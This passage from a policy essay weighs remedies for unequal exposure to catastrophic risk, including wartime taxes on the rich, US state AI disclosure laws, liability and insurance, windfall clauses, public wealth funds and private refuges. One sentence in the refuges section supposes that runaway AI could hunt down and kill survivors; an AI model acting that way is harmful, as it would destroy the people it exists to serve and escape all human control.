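Governments cannot always spread a danger equally. Elderly millionaires are of little use to an army, for example, but the state can tax them more heavily than the people it sends to fight. Scheve and Stasavage's study of such taxes uses the top income tax rates of 20 democracies since 1800 and also covers the American tax increase during the First World War.

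In a Stanford News Service interview, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve said that before 1914 no country's income tax took more than 10% from high earners. Countries that raised mass armies in the First World War then adopted top rates above 70%, and some went above 90% in the Second. Countries that did not mobilise on this scale raised their rates much less.

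Governments also needed the money, but that does not explain why they took so much of it from the rich. Scheve and Stasavage think they did so because ideas about fairness changed. The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their book, sets out the competing arguments. People who believe in equal treatment might want everyone to pay the same rate. Others argue that the rich can afford a higher rate, because an extra dollar of tax is a smaller sacrifice for somebody with $10 million than for somebody with $10,000. The argument that won during the wars was that the rich owed compensation for an advantage the state had given them, such as exemption from the draft.

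This remedy acts on the third and fourth links by giving people who bear the danger a reason to see the system as fair and keep complying. It does not reduce the danger, and a tax on war profits may even make a bad war easier to continue. The two world wars also changed many other things at once. For instance, governments controlled the movement of money abroad, which made it harder for the rich to escape high taxes. With so few wars of this kind, researchers cannot fully separate these causes.

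Scheve and Stasavage doubt that such high tax rates will return in peacetime. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich* reports that they see room for moderate increases if campaigners can point to other inequalities that government action has created. Campaigners could make that case about AI if a government subsidised AI companies or protected them from lawsuits while other people lost their jobs. The case would be harder to make about human extinction because the rich would die too.

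### Disclosure and liability for AI developers

Several American states have begun to require AI companies to disclose dangers they might prefer to hide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for assessing and managing severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting such incidents for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such companies, beginning in 2028.

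The Illinois audits come closest to an independent check, because a company's published framework and incident reports still depend on what the company chooses to write. Disclosure addresses the fear that insiders are hiding something. It may also discourage neglect if customers, investors or legislators respond to what they learn, though only the California law has been in force long enough to have had any effect.

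The penalties are small, and the publicity would probably hurt a company more than the fine. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. For Anthropic, which was worth nearly $1 trillion in May 2026, that maximum is about $1 for every $1 million of the company's value.

Liability could cost a company much more. If courts made AI developers pay for the harm they caused, the developers would have a reason to prevent it even when their leaders were personally safe. But nobody can collect more than a company has. If a company worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that costs $10 trillion, its owners lose at most a tenth of that, so limited liability affects their incentives as much as a shelter that removes 90% of the loss.

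The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked. If a $50 million accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, the expected cost of that disaster was $10 billion, and the court could add that amount to the damages. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe that could destroy it or leave nobody to sue it. However, judges would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a small change in the estimate would change the damages by billions of dollars.

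Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which has a precedent in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if one has an accident too large for its own policy, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. An AI insurer could create a similar incentive by charging careless developers more before anything went wrong. But the nuclear scheme covers only about $16 billion, and Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly ten times that. The act also caps what owners must pay, so the public still bears part of the risk.

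### Sharing the gains from AI

Some proposals would give the public a share of AI's profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely high profits. The promise costs a company little in expectation if made early, when such profits seem unlikely, but is much harder to obtain once the company is earning them. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

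If world output were $100 trillion, a company with annual profits of $100 billion would owe nothing under the clause, while one with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profits. The clause would therefore not affect ordinary fortunes, including most of those that people now resent.

OpenAI's history shows how a promise to share profits can change. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit instead received a stake of about a quarter of the company. That stake may become very valuable, but the people the original promise was meant to benefit had no power to enforce it.

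AI leaders have also made personal pledges. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company will match. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects much of the money to reach nonprofits close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People disagree about whether that would be welcome. The donors would still decide which problems to work on, so the pledges spread their wealth more than their influence. A founder with $10 billion who gave away 80% would also keep $2 billion, a thousand times the $2 million that Hubbard quoted for Zuckerberg's shelter.

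Amodei accepts that private giving is not enough. He supports progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and warns other billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". His warning resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites make concessions. He presents all these measures as ways to buy time and says that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give up power as well as wealth.

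A public wealth fund would give citizens a more secure claim than a pledge. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government, so politicians who want to take the money face opposition from the people who receive it. But a dividend from oil also gives people a reason to want more drilling. Similarly, paying every household a share of AI profits might make voters less willing to slow down a dangerous project.

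Giving people a share of the gains from AI can address the complaint that it makes a few people rich while others lose their jobs. Whether it also addresses complaints about danger depends on how large the danger is. A dividend could help meet Hansson's condition that a system of risk-taking should benefit the people exposed to the risk. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $13 per person, which an AI fund could easily pay.

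An AI leader who joined a race and so raised everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, would owe each person $130,000. For 340 million Americans, the total would be about $44 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. The official figure is meant for much smaller risks, and most people would probably demand more per unit of risk as the danger grew. Even full payment would not make up for the lack of consent, and the money would be useless if the disaster happened before people could spend it.

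### A say for the people exposed

Swedish law normally lets a municipality veto a nuclear waste store on its territory, which gives people close to the danger the power to refuse it. After years of studies and public meetings, the council of Östhammar voted 38 to 7 in 2020 to accept one. People there may have agreed partly because they already lived beside a nuclear power station and had jobs to gain. But because the council could have refused, its vote is much better evidence of consent than silence would have been.

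Giving the public a say affects the second link, because insulated elites can no longer block protection or impose a danger on their own. It also affects the third link, since Beetham's test of legitimacy requires people to show consent through their actions. But people exposed to a risk will not always vote for more protection, as Chapman's study of Victorian towns showed.

So far, AI companies have consulted the public about small decisions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Participants could influence how the chatbot behaved but not whether the company built more powerful ones.

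Larger decisions are difficult because an AI disaster could reach every country. If each country had a veto, a single refusal could stop everything, and if only Americans voted, most of the people at risk would have no say. Elected governments can offer more than a consultation but less than a veto by licensing developers or limiting what they build. Amodei favours close scrutiny of AI companies and thinks bodies outside the executive might need to oversee military AI directly, so that a handful of people cannot command an army of drones alone. These measures are more modest than a public vote on whether to build superintelligence, but legislators could act on them sooner.

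### The case for leaving private protection alone

Most people think they are entitled to protect their families from danger, so a law against private shelters would need a good reason. If the harm comes from the elite's power to block public protection, as in the earlier calculation, a government could tax everyone for that protection and let people build whatever shelters they liked. It also wouldn't have to decide whether a reinforced basement in hurricane country is a storm shelter or a way to withdraw from the common risk.

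People often exaggerate the risk that heavier taxes will drive rich people and their money abroad and leave less for public protection, though the worry is reasonable for a small country with open borders. The sociologist Cristobal Young and colleagues found in *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016) that only about 2.4% of American millionaires moved to another state each year, slightly less than the 2.9% of the general population. Money is easier to move than a household, but the EU Tax Observatory (2023) estimated that tax evasion through offshore accounts had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years, after banks began to report foreigners' accounts automatically. Governments that cooperate can therefore limit fiscal insulation without forbidding anyone to leave.

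Another argument for tolerating shelters is that some might save humanity. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Jebari (2014) proposes underground refuges that could restart civilisation after a disaster that killed everyone else. Each would house about 150 people, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and enough supplies for decades. People would have to live there continuously, because a slow-acting virus could enter with anyone who arrived after an outbreak. Jebari compares the cost with that of a $2 billion submarine but accepts that it might be ten times higher.

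Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, is more sceptical about refuges. A refuge matters only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not. Refuges would not help against runaway AI, which could probably find and kill the survivors. They would not be needed in many smaller disasters, because plenty of people would survive anyway. Submarine crews, existing bunkers and more than 100 largely isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. An engineered pandemic is one of the few cases in which a refuge might hold the only survivors, and Beckstead thinks even that is doubtful.

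Refuges could be more useful if society collapsed but many people survived, because their occupants would have food, skills and organisation in one place. Beckstead also considers a famine in which the remaining food could keep only some people alive. A secret refuge might succeed there because its occupants would not have to share. The benefit to future generations would then depend on refusing to help people starving outside, which is what critics of elite bunkers fear. Beckstead expects that better protection against pandemics and nuclear war would do more good than refuges. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by contrast, argues that refuges show much promise.

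Whether a refuge is a public good depends on what it does for people outside and on who gets in. Jebari would choose most occupants at random, as American courts choose jurors, and replace them about once a year. With one refuge of 150 people in a country of 340 million, anybody's chance of being inside when a disaster struck would be around one in two million. No politician or executive could count on a place, so the refuge would give them no reason to take more risks. A billionaire's bunker might also help civilisation recover, but its owner expects to be inside.

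A whole territory can also serve as a refuge. *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which kept Covid-19 infections low for about two years by restricting entry. Western Australia's border restrictions protected rich and poor residents alike, and the state's leaders lived under the same rules as everyone else. The restrictions also kept out Australians from other states, including some with family there, so even a refuge for more than two million people was a public good only for those inside it.
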